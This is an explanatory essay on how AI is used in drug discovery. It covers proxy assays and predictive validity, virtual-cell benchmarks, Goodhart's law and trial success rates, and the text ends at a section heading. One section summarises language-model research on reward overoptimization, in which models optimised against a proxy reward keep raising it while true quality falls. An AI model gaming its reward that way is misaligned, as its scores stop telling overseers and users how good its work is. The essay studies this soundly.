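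In November, Anthropic used Claude to search 15 billion proteins for relatives of vaults, hollow protein particles whose purpose in human cells is still unknown. Its scientists tested candidates from bacteria and viruses in the laboratory. Fifteen yielded protein that they could purify, and seven of those formed vault-like particles. Qubit's Hungarian report, *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), quotes several outside experts. Edward Marcotte considered the laboratory confirmation the real advance, because earlier research had already hinted at such proteins. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently joined the project as an adviser, found it hard to separate Claude's contribution from that of the company's enormous resources.

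### Can interpretation improve the proxy?

Claude could examine a DNA sequence in moments, but learning what the sequence does requires experiments. Zitnik and her colleagues describe the feedback in biomedicine as sparse, delayed and noisy. It is sparse because a laboratory can test only a few of the hypotheses an AI system can generate. The delays are longer than in machine-learning research, where an agent can often get a score within hours. The feedback is noisy because an experiment can fail even when the hypothesis is right, for example because the cells were unhealthy that day.

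These problems make it hard to learn which interpretations were good. Robin's first discovery involved two rounds of drug tests, which were enough to find a promising compound but far too few to show whether Robin reasons well about eye disease. Zitnik's team calls the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". They propose that scientists choose the experiments while AI keeps a record linking every result to the hypothesis behind it. If the record included failures, researchers could measure how often an AI system's explanations turn out to be right.

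If AI can use what it learns to improve the assay, it will raise ρ as well as search faster, and the poor-proxy explanation will no longer count against it. The simplest way to do this is to detect artefacts. In the earlier example with a ρ of 0.4, only 5% of the selected candidates were good. If software removed half of the bad ones as artefacts without losing any good ones, the share would rise to 9.5%, nearly as high as if ρ were raised to 0.5. But this works only when an artefact leaves some trace in the data, as when a compound glows by itself in a test that measures light. If a drug really works in cells but later fails in people, the cell data may contain no sign of that failure.

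AI could also choose a better assay by reasoning about what the current one leaves out, without comparing the two on about a thousand candidates each. Researchers could tell without testing a thousand drugs that an assay on purified renin could not detect poor absorption. Similarly, an AI system that questioned the choice of target in the FKBP project might have led Vertex to a more relevant test than binding. This kind of reasoning is probably the best reason to expect AI to do more than the screening robots did.

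Robin has already taken a step in this direction by proposing which process to measure as well as which drugs to test. But that process could be a poor proxy even if Robin argued for it well. Robin based its argument on the published literature, where failed experiments are easy to miss. The teams behind Robin and Co-Scientist both want better access to negative and unpublished results. Researchers could check Robin's assay against drugs already tried in dry AMD, without telling the analysts which had worked. However, the disease has few treatments, as Ghareeb (2026) notes in *Robin*, so they would have few successful drugs to compare with the failures.

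## Building predictive models from automated data

Better selection and interpretation make each experiment more useful. A good enough predictive model would let researchers compute the results of many experiments instead of running them. It could also identify candidates that nobody would have thought of testing. Biology already has one such model in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and researchers on several large projects hope to build predictive models of whole cells.

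### Why AlphaFold worked

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold uses the order of the amino acids to predict where the atoms end up. It could learn to do this because crystallographers had spent half a century measuring structures and depositing them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, in a standard format.

Evolution supplied more information. Proteins from different species usually fold the same way even if only 20 to 25% of their amino acids match, according to Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, so a bacterial structure can help predict a human one. Sequences are useful even without known structures. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to fit. A program can therefore compare versions of a protein from thousands of species to work out which amino acids probably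 touch.

Success was also easy to score. In a regular contest called CASP, entrants predicted structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and the organisers checked how closely the predictions matched the measurements.

Cell biology has plenty of data, but little of it is as standard as a protein structure. As the news site Transformer puts it, "There is no Cancer Data Bank". *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology* (Greka, 2026) warns that laboratories in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Cambridge, England, may get different results from the same protocol. Results also transfer imperfectly between species. Basic metabolism is similar across mammals, but the two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's disease reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes found in patients. Models of cells are also hard to score, because a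 cell's state has thousands of parts and researchers disagree about which ones a model must get right. The most important measure for a disease is whether patients get better, which can take years to determine.

### What a virtual cell predicts

Most "virtual cell" models predict a cell's RNA rather than simulate its chemistry. An active gene produces RNA copies of itself, so counting the copies from every gene gives a profile of what the cell is doing. The model takes the profile of untreated cells and a description of a perturbation, such as switching off a gene or adding a drug, and predicts the resulting profile.

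Much of the training data comes from Perturb-seq. In this method, researchers use CRISPR to alter different genes in different cells of the same culture, then read each cell's RNA and identify which gene they altered. Reading the RNA destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after altering a gene. The model has to learn from differences between groups of cells.

With accurate predictions, a researcher trying to push diseased cells towards a healthy state could test every gene on a computer and confirm the best few in the laboratory. Greka considers this the key to finding new drug targets.

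### Deep learning against simple addition

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Five were foundation models, which developers train on large, general collections of cell data and then adapt to particular tasks.

One test used data from leukaemia cells in which researchers had raised the activity of 100 individual genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the individual genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and actual activity of the 1,000 most active genes, and repeated the test with five random splits of the pairs.

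They compared the models with a baseline that adds the two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale. If raising gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and raising gene B quadruples it, the baseline predicts that raising both will multiply it by eight. The baseline used no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors. Other metrics, including the correlation between predicted and observed changes, gave the same overall result.

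Adding two genes' separate effects cannot predict interactions, where the genes together do something that those effects do not suggest. The data contained 5,035 interactions among 124,000 readings. None of the deep learning models found them better than a baseline that always predicted no change from untreated cells, although this is where deep learning should have had an advantage.

The other test used three datasets to measure how well models predicted the effects of altering genes that were not altered in their training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average effect of all the training perturbations, which gives the same prediction for every gene. The most accurate method was a linear model that also used data from a separate set of perturbation experiments. Pretraining on general collections of cells helped only slightly.

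Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review the code, which makes a careless comparison less likely. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models. They work at Pfizer, which would presumably benefit from a deep-learning model that worked.

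### Were the scores fair?

Miller, Mejia and colleagues, in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, replied that the negative results came largely from the metrics. For example, suppose switching off a gene changes 20 of 2,000 other genes by one unit each. A baseline that predicts no change in any gene has a total squared error of 20. A model that gets all 20 exactly right but is wrong by 0.15 on each of the remaining 1,980 has a total squared error of about 45. The baseline scores better, even though only the model's predictions show which genes respond.

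*Diversity by Design* (2025) proposes giving more weight to the genes that respond, and placing each score on a scale between an uninformative prediction and a very good one. Training models on the weighted error also improved them. *Systema* (Viñas Torné and colleagues, 2025) identified a different flaw. Perturbed cells often differ from untreated ones in ways that have little to do with which gene was perturbed, so a model can achieve a high correlation by learning what perturbed cells have in common. Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber presented both proposals at an EMBL workshop in 2025. When *Nature Biotechnology* published the paper by Miller's team in 2026, its title had changed from "do outperform" to "can outperform".

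Miller's team is probably right that squared error hides useful predictions, but *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a range of metrics and still found large errors. It compared six prediction models with three simpler reference models. On immune cells from new donors, every model's predicted changes correlated with the real ones at above 0.9, but only about 35% of the 50 genes they ranked as most affected were in the real top 50. For new pairs of genes, this share was below 20% for every model, even when both genes had appeared separately in the training data.

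The models had similar trouble with new drugs. Two models correctly predicted the direction of about 81% of the significant changes, but the changes they predicted were less than a third of the real size. A linear model came closest on size but predicted direction no better than chance. No model came first in all four kinds of test, and reference models came first in two.

*Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative* describes a yearly contest modelled on CASP and set up by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. For the 2025 contest, the institute measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells, each with one of 300 genes turned down. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions. The contest scored each prediction on whether it matched the measured effect of turning down that gene better than the effects of turning down other genes, whether it identified the affected genes, and its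 average error across all genes.

Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost every entry had a larger average error than the simple baseline. The scoring did not penalise this, so the leading teams focused on the other two metrics, and one team showed that exaggerating predictions could raise the matching score. The winners, from BioMap, reported that purely AI-based methods did not consistently beat statistical baselines, so they fed average gene activity into their neural network. The contest therefore provided a common test, but its score is not yet as trustworthy as CASP's.

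Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a harder task. Entrants receive only untreated profiles from six cell lines and must predict what happens when researchers turn down particular genes in those cells. Arc is scoring entries on six metrics this time and has scheduled the results for mid to late November 2026.

Deep learning can now beat simple baselines on some reasonable metrics, but no model leads overall. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, says the jury is "still out". *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, from July 2026, reports another success for a simple method on four datasets. The newest large models may do better. X-Cell, a model with up to 4.9 billion parameters from the biotechnology company Xaira, reportedly predicts responses in human immune cells even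 though its training included no perturbation data from those cells. VCBench, whose data all came from studies published between 2016 and 2022, did not include X-Cell.

### Koller's argument about the wrong locks

Even an excellent cell model might not produce many more medicines. Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the drug company insitro, argued in a 2026 essay that people who expect quick cures from AI assume that scientists already understand human biology well enough. According to Shaywitz, Koller divides drug discovery into three steps: disease to mechanism, mechanism to drug, and drug to patient.

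AI has advanced mostly in the middle step, where cheap binding tests give programs plenty of data and fast feedback. But drugs seldom fail because they bind poorly. Koller's companion notes in Deep Phenotype cite a study of 640 drugs in late-stage trials, of which 54% failed. Inadequate efficacy accounted for 57% of the failures and safety for 17%. According to Shaywitz, Koller says researchers have become good at making drugs that bind their targets, but often choose the wrong targets.

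Greka's own research illustrates the difference between the first two steps. Her team spent more than five years finding the mechanism behind an inherited kidney disease, in which a faulty protein gets stuck inside cells. Once they knew which protein to target, AlphaFold helped them find a drug candidate unusually quickly. The candidate has worked in human cells and mice, but not yet in patients.

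Koller thinks more reasoning will not solve the first step, because nobody has measured enough of the relevant biology. She points out that companies crowd around familiar mechanisms. In 2024, about a quarter of the industry's 13,600 drug-target pairs involved 37 targets. Before the pandemic, around 100 new targets entered the pipeline each year. That number had fallen to 30, although the pipeline had nearly doubled since 2015. This fits her argument, but companies may also prefer familiar targets because they are safer investments.

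Much of the last step is spent waiting. Deep Phenotype estimates that a drug takes 108 months to get from candidate to launch, and that researchers spend 54 of those months treating and following patients. If AI removed about half of the administrative work and a little of the preclinical work, the total would fall by 11 to 17%, based on the paper's own assumptions about what AI can speed up. Better measures of early benefit could also shorten the waiting, but finding them requires understanding the disease.

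Koller wants researchers to measure how human cells and tissues respond to perturbations, and to build models for particular diseases. She does not think they need a complete model of human biology. Her proposal is close to the strategy of her company, insitro, so she has an interest in the conclusion. Shaywitz largely agrees but adds two qualifications. A drug with the right mechanism can still fail to show efficacy because it never reached the right tissue or because the trial was badly designed. Human genetics or a well-tested biomarker can also predict what will help patients before anyone understands why.

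### Counting the combinations

Koller distinguishes the volume of data from its coverage. Existing single-cell data take up 10 to 50 terabytes, while AlphaFold's database of 214 million predicted structures takes up only one or two terabytes. But the cell data come from relatively few conditions. Tahoe-100M, the largest drug dataset, has more than 100 million cells but covers only about 1,100 treatments in 50 cancer cell lines, or at most 55,000 combinations. Measuring more cells under the same conditions makes the averages more precise but doesn't show what happens under other conditions.

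The number of possible conditions grows very quickly. Suppose researchers want to switch off each of the 19,400 human protein-coding genes in 400 cell types, a conservative figure for the human body. They also want to test three strengths and four time points.

| What the researchers vary | Number of conditions |
|---|---|
| Single genes in one cell type | 19,400 |
| Single genes in 400 cell types | 7.8 million |
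| The same, at 3 strengths and 4 times | 93 million |
| Pairs of genes, with the same cell types, strengths and times | 900 billion |

At 100 cells for each condition, the single-gene experiments would need 9.3 billion cells, about 360 times as many as the 25.6 million in Xaira's X-Atlas/Pisces, the largest dataset of this kind. If laboratories doubled their output every year, they would reach that size in eight or nine years. The pairs would need 90 trillion cells, about three times as many as there are in a human body, and another 13 years of doubling. These estimates exclude drugs, differences between patients, and the effects of disease.

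However, a model needs less data than the number of conditions suggests. AlphaFold's developers had fewer than 200,000 measured structures and predicted over a thousand times as many. In the leukaemia data, only about 4% of the readings for gene pairs differed detectably from the sum of the two genes' separate effects, so measurements of single genes can replace most measurements of pairs, at least for those genes in those cells. That 4% may contain many of the most interesting effects, but predicting the rest does not require measuring 900 billion conditions.

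How much data a model needs depends on how well it can generalise, and current models generalise only moderately well. In *VCBench*, the models got the direction of the effect wrong for 36% of the most strongly affected genes when neither gene in a pair had appeared in the training data. This fell to 23% when both had appeared, so better coverage of single genes would probably improve predictions for pairs too.

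### Data made for models

Biologists collected most existing data to answer particular questions, not to train models, and they often left out details that a model would need. An automated laboratory can create a better training set by using one protocol for thousands of perturbations, putting untreated cells in every batch, and recording failures. Drug companies such as Recursion have built image collections this way. An investor told Transformer that he tends to favour biotechnology companies with a new way to produce data where none exist.

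Biohub, a research institute that Priscilla Chan co-founded, has one of the largest programmes. Chan (2026) argues in *If AI Can Model Cells, Science Can Deliver Cures* that protein models succeeded because they had large databases, and that cell models need an equivalent. Biohub has committed $100 million for the wider scientific community to generate data. It is also developing new ways to measure cells, as part of a $400 million commitment that includes microscopes for observing millions to billions of cells inside living organisms. Its partners include the Arc Institute, the Broad Institute and NVIDIA.

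Chan's plan answers part of Koller's objection, because it would measure things nobody has measured before rather than just add more cells from the usual cell lines. But Chan goes too far when she writes that the possible cures would be "limited only by the scale of the models", because some measurements do not get much faster with money or robots. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company that studies ageing, gives the lifespan of primates as an example.

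More data can also make predictions worse. Mao and colleagues trained models on perturbation experiments from several studies of the same leukaemia cell line and tested them on another study. Adding one dataset improved the average score on all six metrics, but adding another from the same original study worsened all six. Using four times as many cells from the same datasets helped when the researchers first adjusted the data to match the untreated cells in the test study, but made little difference when they pooled the data without adjustment.

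A closed-loop laboratory could try to choose the most useful data, as active learning does for single experiments. Mao's team found that datasets helped more often when their perturbations and responses were similar to those in the target study. But the team had to measure the target responses to judge that similarity, and choosing the right data beforehand remains unsolved.

### Data, algorithms or relevance

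Better algorithms alone are unlikely to be enough. Simple and complex models have performed similarly on the same data, and changing how a model learns can improve one ability while weakening another. When Mao and colleagues changed one model's training objective, the share of real changes whose direction it predicted correctly rose from 79% to 88%, but the share of the top 50 genes it identified fell from 14% to 4%. The shortage of suitable data currently looks like the larger problem for predicting how cells respond, and automated laboratories can reduce that shortage.

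For drug discovery, relevance is harder to fix. A virtual cell that reproduced Perturb-seq perfectly would let researchers test as many perturbations as they liked, but its predictive validity would be no higher than that of the real experiment. In *How did we get a regression model to the top*, Turbine, which entered Arc's contest, calls RNA "only a fingerprint" of the cell's state and recommends judging virtual cells by how well they perform in the intended application.

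A virtual cell could increase predictive validity if it worked for cells that are closer to the patient but that laboratories cannot perturb. Arc cites rare cells, and diseased cells that die or change in culture, as reasons for its 2026 contest. Predictions for these cells would be very valuable, but researchers could not run the experiments needed to check them directly. They would have to rely on the model's record with other cells, which gets worse as the cells differ more from the training data. When Mao's team tested models on cancer cell lines chosen to be unlike those in the training data, the overlap between the predicted and real top 50 genes was 21% lower than for randomly chosen lines.

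Diseases with a single genetic cause offer an easier starting point. Greka wants to put thousands of disease-causing mutations into several types of human cell and train models on the cells' responses. Every mutation in that dataset would have a known link to a human disease, while a genome-wide screen also covers roughly 12,000 genes not yet linked to one.

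## Proxy assays and the gap between laboratory and patient

A closed loop raises whatever score its software optimises. If that score leaves out something patients need, it can rise for months without the loop producing a better drug. Drug chemists learned this in the 1980s and 1990s, when they ran a similar loop by hand with potency as the score.

### Potency first

In the early years of target-based discovery, chemists picked the compounds that bound most tightly to a protein and left testing in more realistic biological systems until later. Scannell told Lubroth that this produced compounds that were "really bad on lots of other dimensions that matter".

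The gap between laboratory and patient exists partly because a drug needs more than potency. Suppose it needs four other properties, such as good absorption and low toxicity, and three compounds in ten have each one. If the properties are unrelated to potency and to each other, only 0.8% of the most potent compounds will have all four. Choosing the most potent compound from a million instead of a thousand would not improve those odds.

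Chemists could also make the odds worse by adding atoms to help a molecule bind its target, because those atoms also make it larger, and large molecules tend to be harder to absorb. By the time an animal test revealed the problem, the parts of the molecule that had to be removed might be the ones that made it potent.

Ranking compounds by potency can even put them in the wrong order. *Gaps between medical biology and AI drug discovery* (Yin, Fu and Wang, 2025) points out that a weaker binder can act on its target about as effectively as a stronger one if it is smaller and more soluble in fat, because more of it gets into the cell. A loop that optimised binding alone would discard the weaker binder early.

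### What optimisation does to an imperfect score

Even with a well-behaved proxy, the top candidate's score overstates its expected true value. In the correlation model with a ρ of 0.4, the best of a hundred candidates scores 2.5 standard deviations above average and has an expected true value of 1.0. The best of a million scores 4.9 and has an expected true value of 1.9. The second compound is better, but its score exceeds its expected value by almost twice as much. This shrinkage is harmless in itself, but a company that takes the score at face value will expect too much of its trials.

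The score also becomes less informative among the top candidates. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that when true values and errors both follow normal distributions, raising the passing score pushes the correlation between score and value among the candidates that pass towards zero. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The average true value of those candidates keeps rising, so they call this case benign. They prove this for true values that vary more than the errors do, but in the correlation model the average rises for any ρ above zero. A laboratory in this position can trust the score to produce a shortlist, but would do better to rank the shortlisted compounds with a different test.

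Very large errors are more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if they are frequent enough, further optimisation can become useless or even harmful. The following table gives a simple calculated example for an assay with a ρ of 0.4. In the last column, one compound in a thousand interferes with the detector and gets an enormous score whatever its true value.

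| Compounds tested | Value of the top scorer, ordinary errors only | Value of the top scorer, with interference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 0.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.94 | 1.30 |

When some compounds interfere with the assay, the top-scoring compound from a screen of a thousand is worse than the one from a screen of a hundred, because the larger set probably contains a compound that produces a false signal. The top-scoring compound improves again in very large screens only because the laboratory is then picking the best of many such compounds.

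In a blind screen, these compounds turn up only as often as they occur in the library. An optimiser can do worse, because it learns which structures score well and proposes more of them. The supplement to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* describes a search for chemical features that distinguish bitter compounds from others, in which the highest-ranked features were pieces of sugar rings. Natural products often contain sugars and are often bitter, so the software may have learned a pattern that comes from the choice of compounds in the dataset. A program that used this pattern to design bitter molecules would probably add sugars to all of them.

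Laboratories can catch some of these errors by measuring the same effect in another way. For example, a compound's glow will not distort a test that does not use light. But if the model system lacks the disease, compounds can work in the mice, and every measurement can be accurate, yet the compounds can still fail in people. ρ is then close to zero, so neither a larger screen nor a better search will help.

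### Evidence from language models

Drug companies rarely find out the true value of the candidates they reject, so they can't watch a proxy fail as they optimise it. Researchers can watch this happen with language models, where they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judges, which let them check the true score at every stage. The true score rose at first, then fell while the proxy's score kept rising. The relationship between the two scores was similar whether they trained the language model or picked the best of many answers.

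*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when very large errors in the proxy are common enough, optimising it can leave no true gain. Penalising the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, a popular safeguard, does not prevent this. For less extreme errors, combining several reward models or marking down uncertain scores can reduce the damage, according to the summary of earlier work in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

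Aouad and colleagues also asked how the gain depends on the data behind the proxy. They had a 70-billion-parameter model judge up to 300,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimised against those. The true gain followed this rule closely:

gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

Here M is the number of judged pairs, and K measures how far the optimised model has moved from its starting behaviour. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further benefit and may do harm. More data raises the maximum benefit slowly, by about 40% when the number of judged pairs goes from a thousand to a million. The mathematics is close to the model of a drug screen because both involve picking the largest of many normally distributed numbers using imperfect information.

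In drug discovery, M corresponds to what researchers know about results in patients. Robots can add millions of assay readings without adding any data from patients. The comparison is loose, because each of Aouad's pairs gives direct, if noisy, information about the true score, and biologists also have knowledge that doesn't come from past trials. But it suggests that a laboratory with plenty of data could still reach a low ceiling quite early.

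### Ligands, conditions and decisions

Bender and colleagues explain in a 2026 Perspective in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* why seemingly plentiful data may be of little help in drug research. Shaywitz, a co-author, describes their argument.

A ligand only has to bind to its target, but a drug must also have workable physical properties, have little effect on most other proteins, reach the right tissue in a sufficient amount, be acceptably safe and help the patient. An AI program can therefore become excellent at finding ligands without much improving a project's chances of producing a drug, and it would then repeat the mistake of potency-first discovery.

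Biological data also depend on experimental conditions. A result from one cell type at one concentration may reveal little about another, so combining datasets can mix different quantities that look alike. Yin and colleagues describe two assays that both report an inhibition constant, a standard measure of potency, for the same human receptor. One measured how well a compound displaced a radioactive tracer from receptors in pieces of cell membrane, and the other measured how well it stopped white blood cells from becoming active. A model trained on both sets of numbers learns to predict two different quantities as if they were the same. Adding a written description of each assay to the training data has helped only modestly.

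The Perspective's most useful idea for judging AI-run laboratories is the distinction between validating a model and validating the process that uses it. Two models can have nearly the same overall accuracy but be good at different jobs. One may be better at picking out the few compounds worth making, which is what a team choosing 20 compounds from a million needs. The other may be better at rejecting compounds that will turn out to be toxic, which is what a team with 20 compounds ready for animal tests needs. Validating the process means checking whether using the model changes which experiment the team runs, which compound it advances or which project it stops, and whether those decisions turn out better.

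By this standard, an acceleration factor validates only the search. To validate the process, a company would have to run comparable projects with and without the AI system and compare how the resulting candidates did in people. That would take years, which helps explain why developers report search results.

### Raising predictive validity

Human genetics is one of the more promising ways to choose a better target. If people born with a less active version of a gene seldom get a disease, they provide something like a natural trial of a drug that blocks the gene's product. Genetic evidence roughly doubles the chance of success, but if only one project in ten succeeded before, four in five would still fail. The evidence concerns the target, so it can't show that a particular molecule will reach the right tissue or that treatment will still work once the disease has begun. BioCryst had unusually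 strong genetic evidence for peldesine's target, but the cream did no better than a placebo.

Some good drugs would also fail a genetic test because they have no single target. Scannell points out that many psychiatric drugs act on a mixture of receptors, and that scientists still dispute how the diabetes drug metformin works. A company that insisted on genetic evidence might improve its average and still miss drugs like these.

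Tissue from patients can make an assay more realistic. Drug Target Review's *The predictive validity crisis*, by Singh and Scannell, gives the example of Vertex's cystic fibrosis drugs. The disease comes from a faulty channel that carries chloride through cell membranes. Vertex restored the channel's activity in patients' cells in the laboratory, which was strong evidence that a drug would help if it wasn't toxic. The channel also controls the salt in sweat, so the company could check the effect in people within days, and a fall in sweat chloride predicted better long-term lung function.

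Cystic fibrosis was an unusually good case because one molecular defect causes it. Cells from someone with Alzheimer's disease carry that person's genes, but they have not aged for decades in a brain. Patient tissue is likely to help most when the cells in the dish contain the important part of the disease.

Organ chips, small devices in which human cells grow in conditions resembling an organ, may have a similar limit. Scannell has worked with Emulate, which makes them, on the financial value of better tests for liver damage. Toxicity is a sensible place to start because a drug may harm liver cells directly, so testing for it doesn't require a model of the disease. But safety problems accounted for 17% of the failures in the late-stage trials that Koller cites, and a perfect liver chip would prevent only some of those.

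Using several models can help even if each one is mediocre. If 12 models each have a ρ of 0.4 and their errors are independent, averaging their results gives a combined ρ of about 0.83. If the models' scores correlate with each other at 0.5, the combined ρ is only 0.54, and adding more models of the same kind cannot raise it above 0.57. The diversity of the models therefore matters more than their number, and this is also true of AI models, because those trained on the same assay all learn its faults.

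A biomarker, such as the salt in a patient's sweat, can indicate early whether a drug works in people, but only after researchers have shown that it predicts the later outcome. Shaywitz learned how hard this is when he worked in experimental medicine at Merck. Teams wanted extensive validation before they would stop a project because of a biomarker, and regulators want far more before they accept one in place of a clinical outcome. Validation requires records of both the marker and the outcome in the same patients, so the first project that uses a biomarker saves little time.

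Trials can also measure the clinical outcome badly. Singh and Scannell tell an apocryphal story about a trial for a neurological disease that compared how far patients could walk in six minutes. Patients who arrived early parked beside the clinic and did well, while latecomers parked 500 metres away and were tired before the test began. Even a good laboratory model would have seemed useless, because it could not have predicted results that depended on where patients parked.

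### Putting a price on a better decision

Most drug companies can't calculate what a better assay is worth. They usually value a project by multiplying its expected reward by the probability of passing each stage, then subtracting the expected costs. This calculation doesn't distinguish passing a good candidate from passing a bad one.

Suppose one candidate in ten is good, and two possible trials would each pass 40% of all candidates. The first trial passes half of the good ones, so 12.5% of the candidates it passes are good. The second passes nine-tenths of the good ones, so the share is 22.5%. If the next trial costs $100 million per candidate, a company will spend $800 million for each good candidate it tests after the first trial, but only $444 million after the second. The usual calculation gives both trials the same value because they have the same pass rate.

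Mellnik and Scannell's three-part model includes this difference. It distinguishes the result a team observes, the result the same test would give without noise, and the candidate's real capacity to succeed medically and commercially. The first two differ because of random error. Predictive validity is how closely the last two correspond, so a large, precise trial can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing.

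They illustrate it with a typical pipeline in which about 5% of the initial candidates are good enough to be profitable:

| Stage | Predictive validity (ρ) | Candidates that pass | Share of passing candidates that are good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 0.50 | 69% | 6% |
| Phase I | 0.60 | 54% | 11% |
| Phase II | 0.65 | 34% | 24% |
| Phase III and approval | 0.80 | 61% | 38% |

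Under 8% of candidates pass every stage, and most of those are not good enough to be profitable. The same figures imply that the pipeline rejects about two-fifths of the good candidates. If every test had a ρ of zero, just as many candidates would pass each stage, but the share of good ones would stay at 5%. A company could therefore have normal pass rates while learning nothing about its drugs.

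The model can also be used to estimate the monetary value of a better assay. If a good drug is worth $100 million and a new assay raises the share of good drugs among approved candidates by one percentage point, the assay adds $1 million, on average, to the value of each approved candidate. An assay's value therefore depends on the market as well as on its accuracy, and an equally accurate assay is worth less for a rare disease than for a common one unless a higher drug price makes up the difference.

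These figures are illustrative, since Mellnik and Scannell did not measure the correlations and instead chose values that roughly reproduce the industry's pass rates. A company can use their model to calculate how much to pay for an assay if it knows how much the assay improves ρ, but that is usually the hardest thing to find out. The model can still help with decisions that don't need a precise figure, such as whether a modest improvement could repay its cost.

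### Why companies underinvest in assays

Better valuation would correct only part of the incentive problem. A patent lets a company keep most of the profit from a new molecule, but knowledge about which assay works tends to spread. Scannell recalls cancer researchers who knew their models were poor but saw little reason to build better ones. Once they published early trial results, competitors would learn the target and could make their own drugs against it without paying for the model.

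Vertex is a partial exception, since it used its assay to develop its own drugs. A company with a lead in one disease may keep enough of the benefit to justify developing an assay. For diseases where rivals can catch up quickly, Shaywitz suggests that disease foundations, public funders or groups of companies should pay. This seems sensible because most of the benefit goes to others rather than the inventor.

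Career incentives also help keep poor models in use. Scannell says that specialists rarely call their own models rubbish because they fear that managers will cancel their projects. Academics gain little from spending years checking whether a mouse responds to known drugs as people do, while an exciting false result may get them into a leading journal. Scannell and Singh add that companies often use a model because a contractor already offers it or because a scientist used it as a student. In cancer research, companies also pay for animal studies partly because doctors and patients expect them, even though the animals predict human results poorly.

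AI could strengthen the case for better assays by making candidates cheaper. Mellnik and Scannell describe candidates and decision tools as complements: each makes the other more valuable. A company with a thousand plausible molecules and money for one trial has more to gain from choosing well than a company with only two molecules. But Scannell's work with economists suggests that large companies further down the pipeline, rather than the assay's inventor, may capture much of the value.

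### Better proxies first, then more throughput

The best reply to these objections is that researchers can choose better assays before they apply AI. Scannell told Lubroth that adding quantity to quality is "very powerful", and he is enthusiastic about teams that first find an assay that captures the right biology and then use modern tools, including AI, to get more from it. He names Noetik, which he thinks starts from human data, and Axiom, which predicts toxicity, though he admits he is largely guessing from the outside. He also praises three companies he advises, so his examples are not independent evidence that the approach works.

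AI might help because modern assays can record far more than a person can use. An image of diseased tissue may contain thousands of measurable features, some of which could predict a drug's effect better than the one a biologist would pick. Software could look for the predictive ones by comparing the features with the results of past human drug trials.

This search can go wrong in the same way as a search for drugs. Suppose the software compares 1,000 features, unrelated to each other or to what happens in patients, with the outcomes of 30 drugs. By chance, the best feature will correlate with the outcomes at about 0.55. It would look better than many real proxies, and an AI system could probably supply a plausible biological explanation for it. Researchers can protect themselves by setting some of the drugs aside and testing the chosen feature on those, but with only 30 drugs they can't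 set many aside.

Human trials that collected the same rich measurements would add to that record, even when a drug failed. Bender and his colleagues want researchers to keep updating preclinical models with clinical results, and to establish that a proxy predicts the outcome before generating data at scale. Validating the proxy first could delay an automated laboratory for years if the disease progresses slowly, but the robots become much more valuable once the proxy is good.

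## How AI-derived drugs have fared in human trials

Researchers have compared how often AI-derived drugs pass each phase of human trials with the usual pass rates. So far these drugs have done better than others in the first phase and about as well in the second, and very few have finished the third. No company has published a comparison of matched drug projects run with and without AI.

### What each phase tests

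In Phase I, researchers give a drug to a small group of people, usually the first to take it, to check that it is safe and see how the body absorbs and removes it. Phase II is the first serious test of whether the drug helps patients. Phase III repeats that test in a much larger group, and regulators rely mainly on the result when deciding whether to approve the drug.

BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites estimates from PitchBook, an investment data company, that 40 to 65% of drugs pass Phase I and 29% pass Phase II. Other estimates for Phase II are closer to 40%. In Mellnik and Scannell's typical pipeline, 61% of the drugs that reach Phase III pass it and win approval. At these rates, about one in ten drugs that enter Phase I wins approval. IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product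 Launches in 2023* gives a similar overall rate of 10.8%.

Each phase of human testing tends to take two to four years, including recruitment and the gaps between trials. For cancer drugs, the three phases together average 10.8 years, according to the review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

The two explanations of past failure predict different Phase II results. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase I mainly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. Better molecules should therefore raise the Phase I success rate, but if poor proxies are the main problem, the Phase II rate should stay near its usual level. The division is imperfect because a drug can also fail Phase II when too little of it reaches the right tissue.

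### Better in Phase I, average in Phase II

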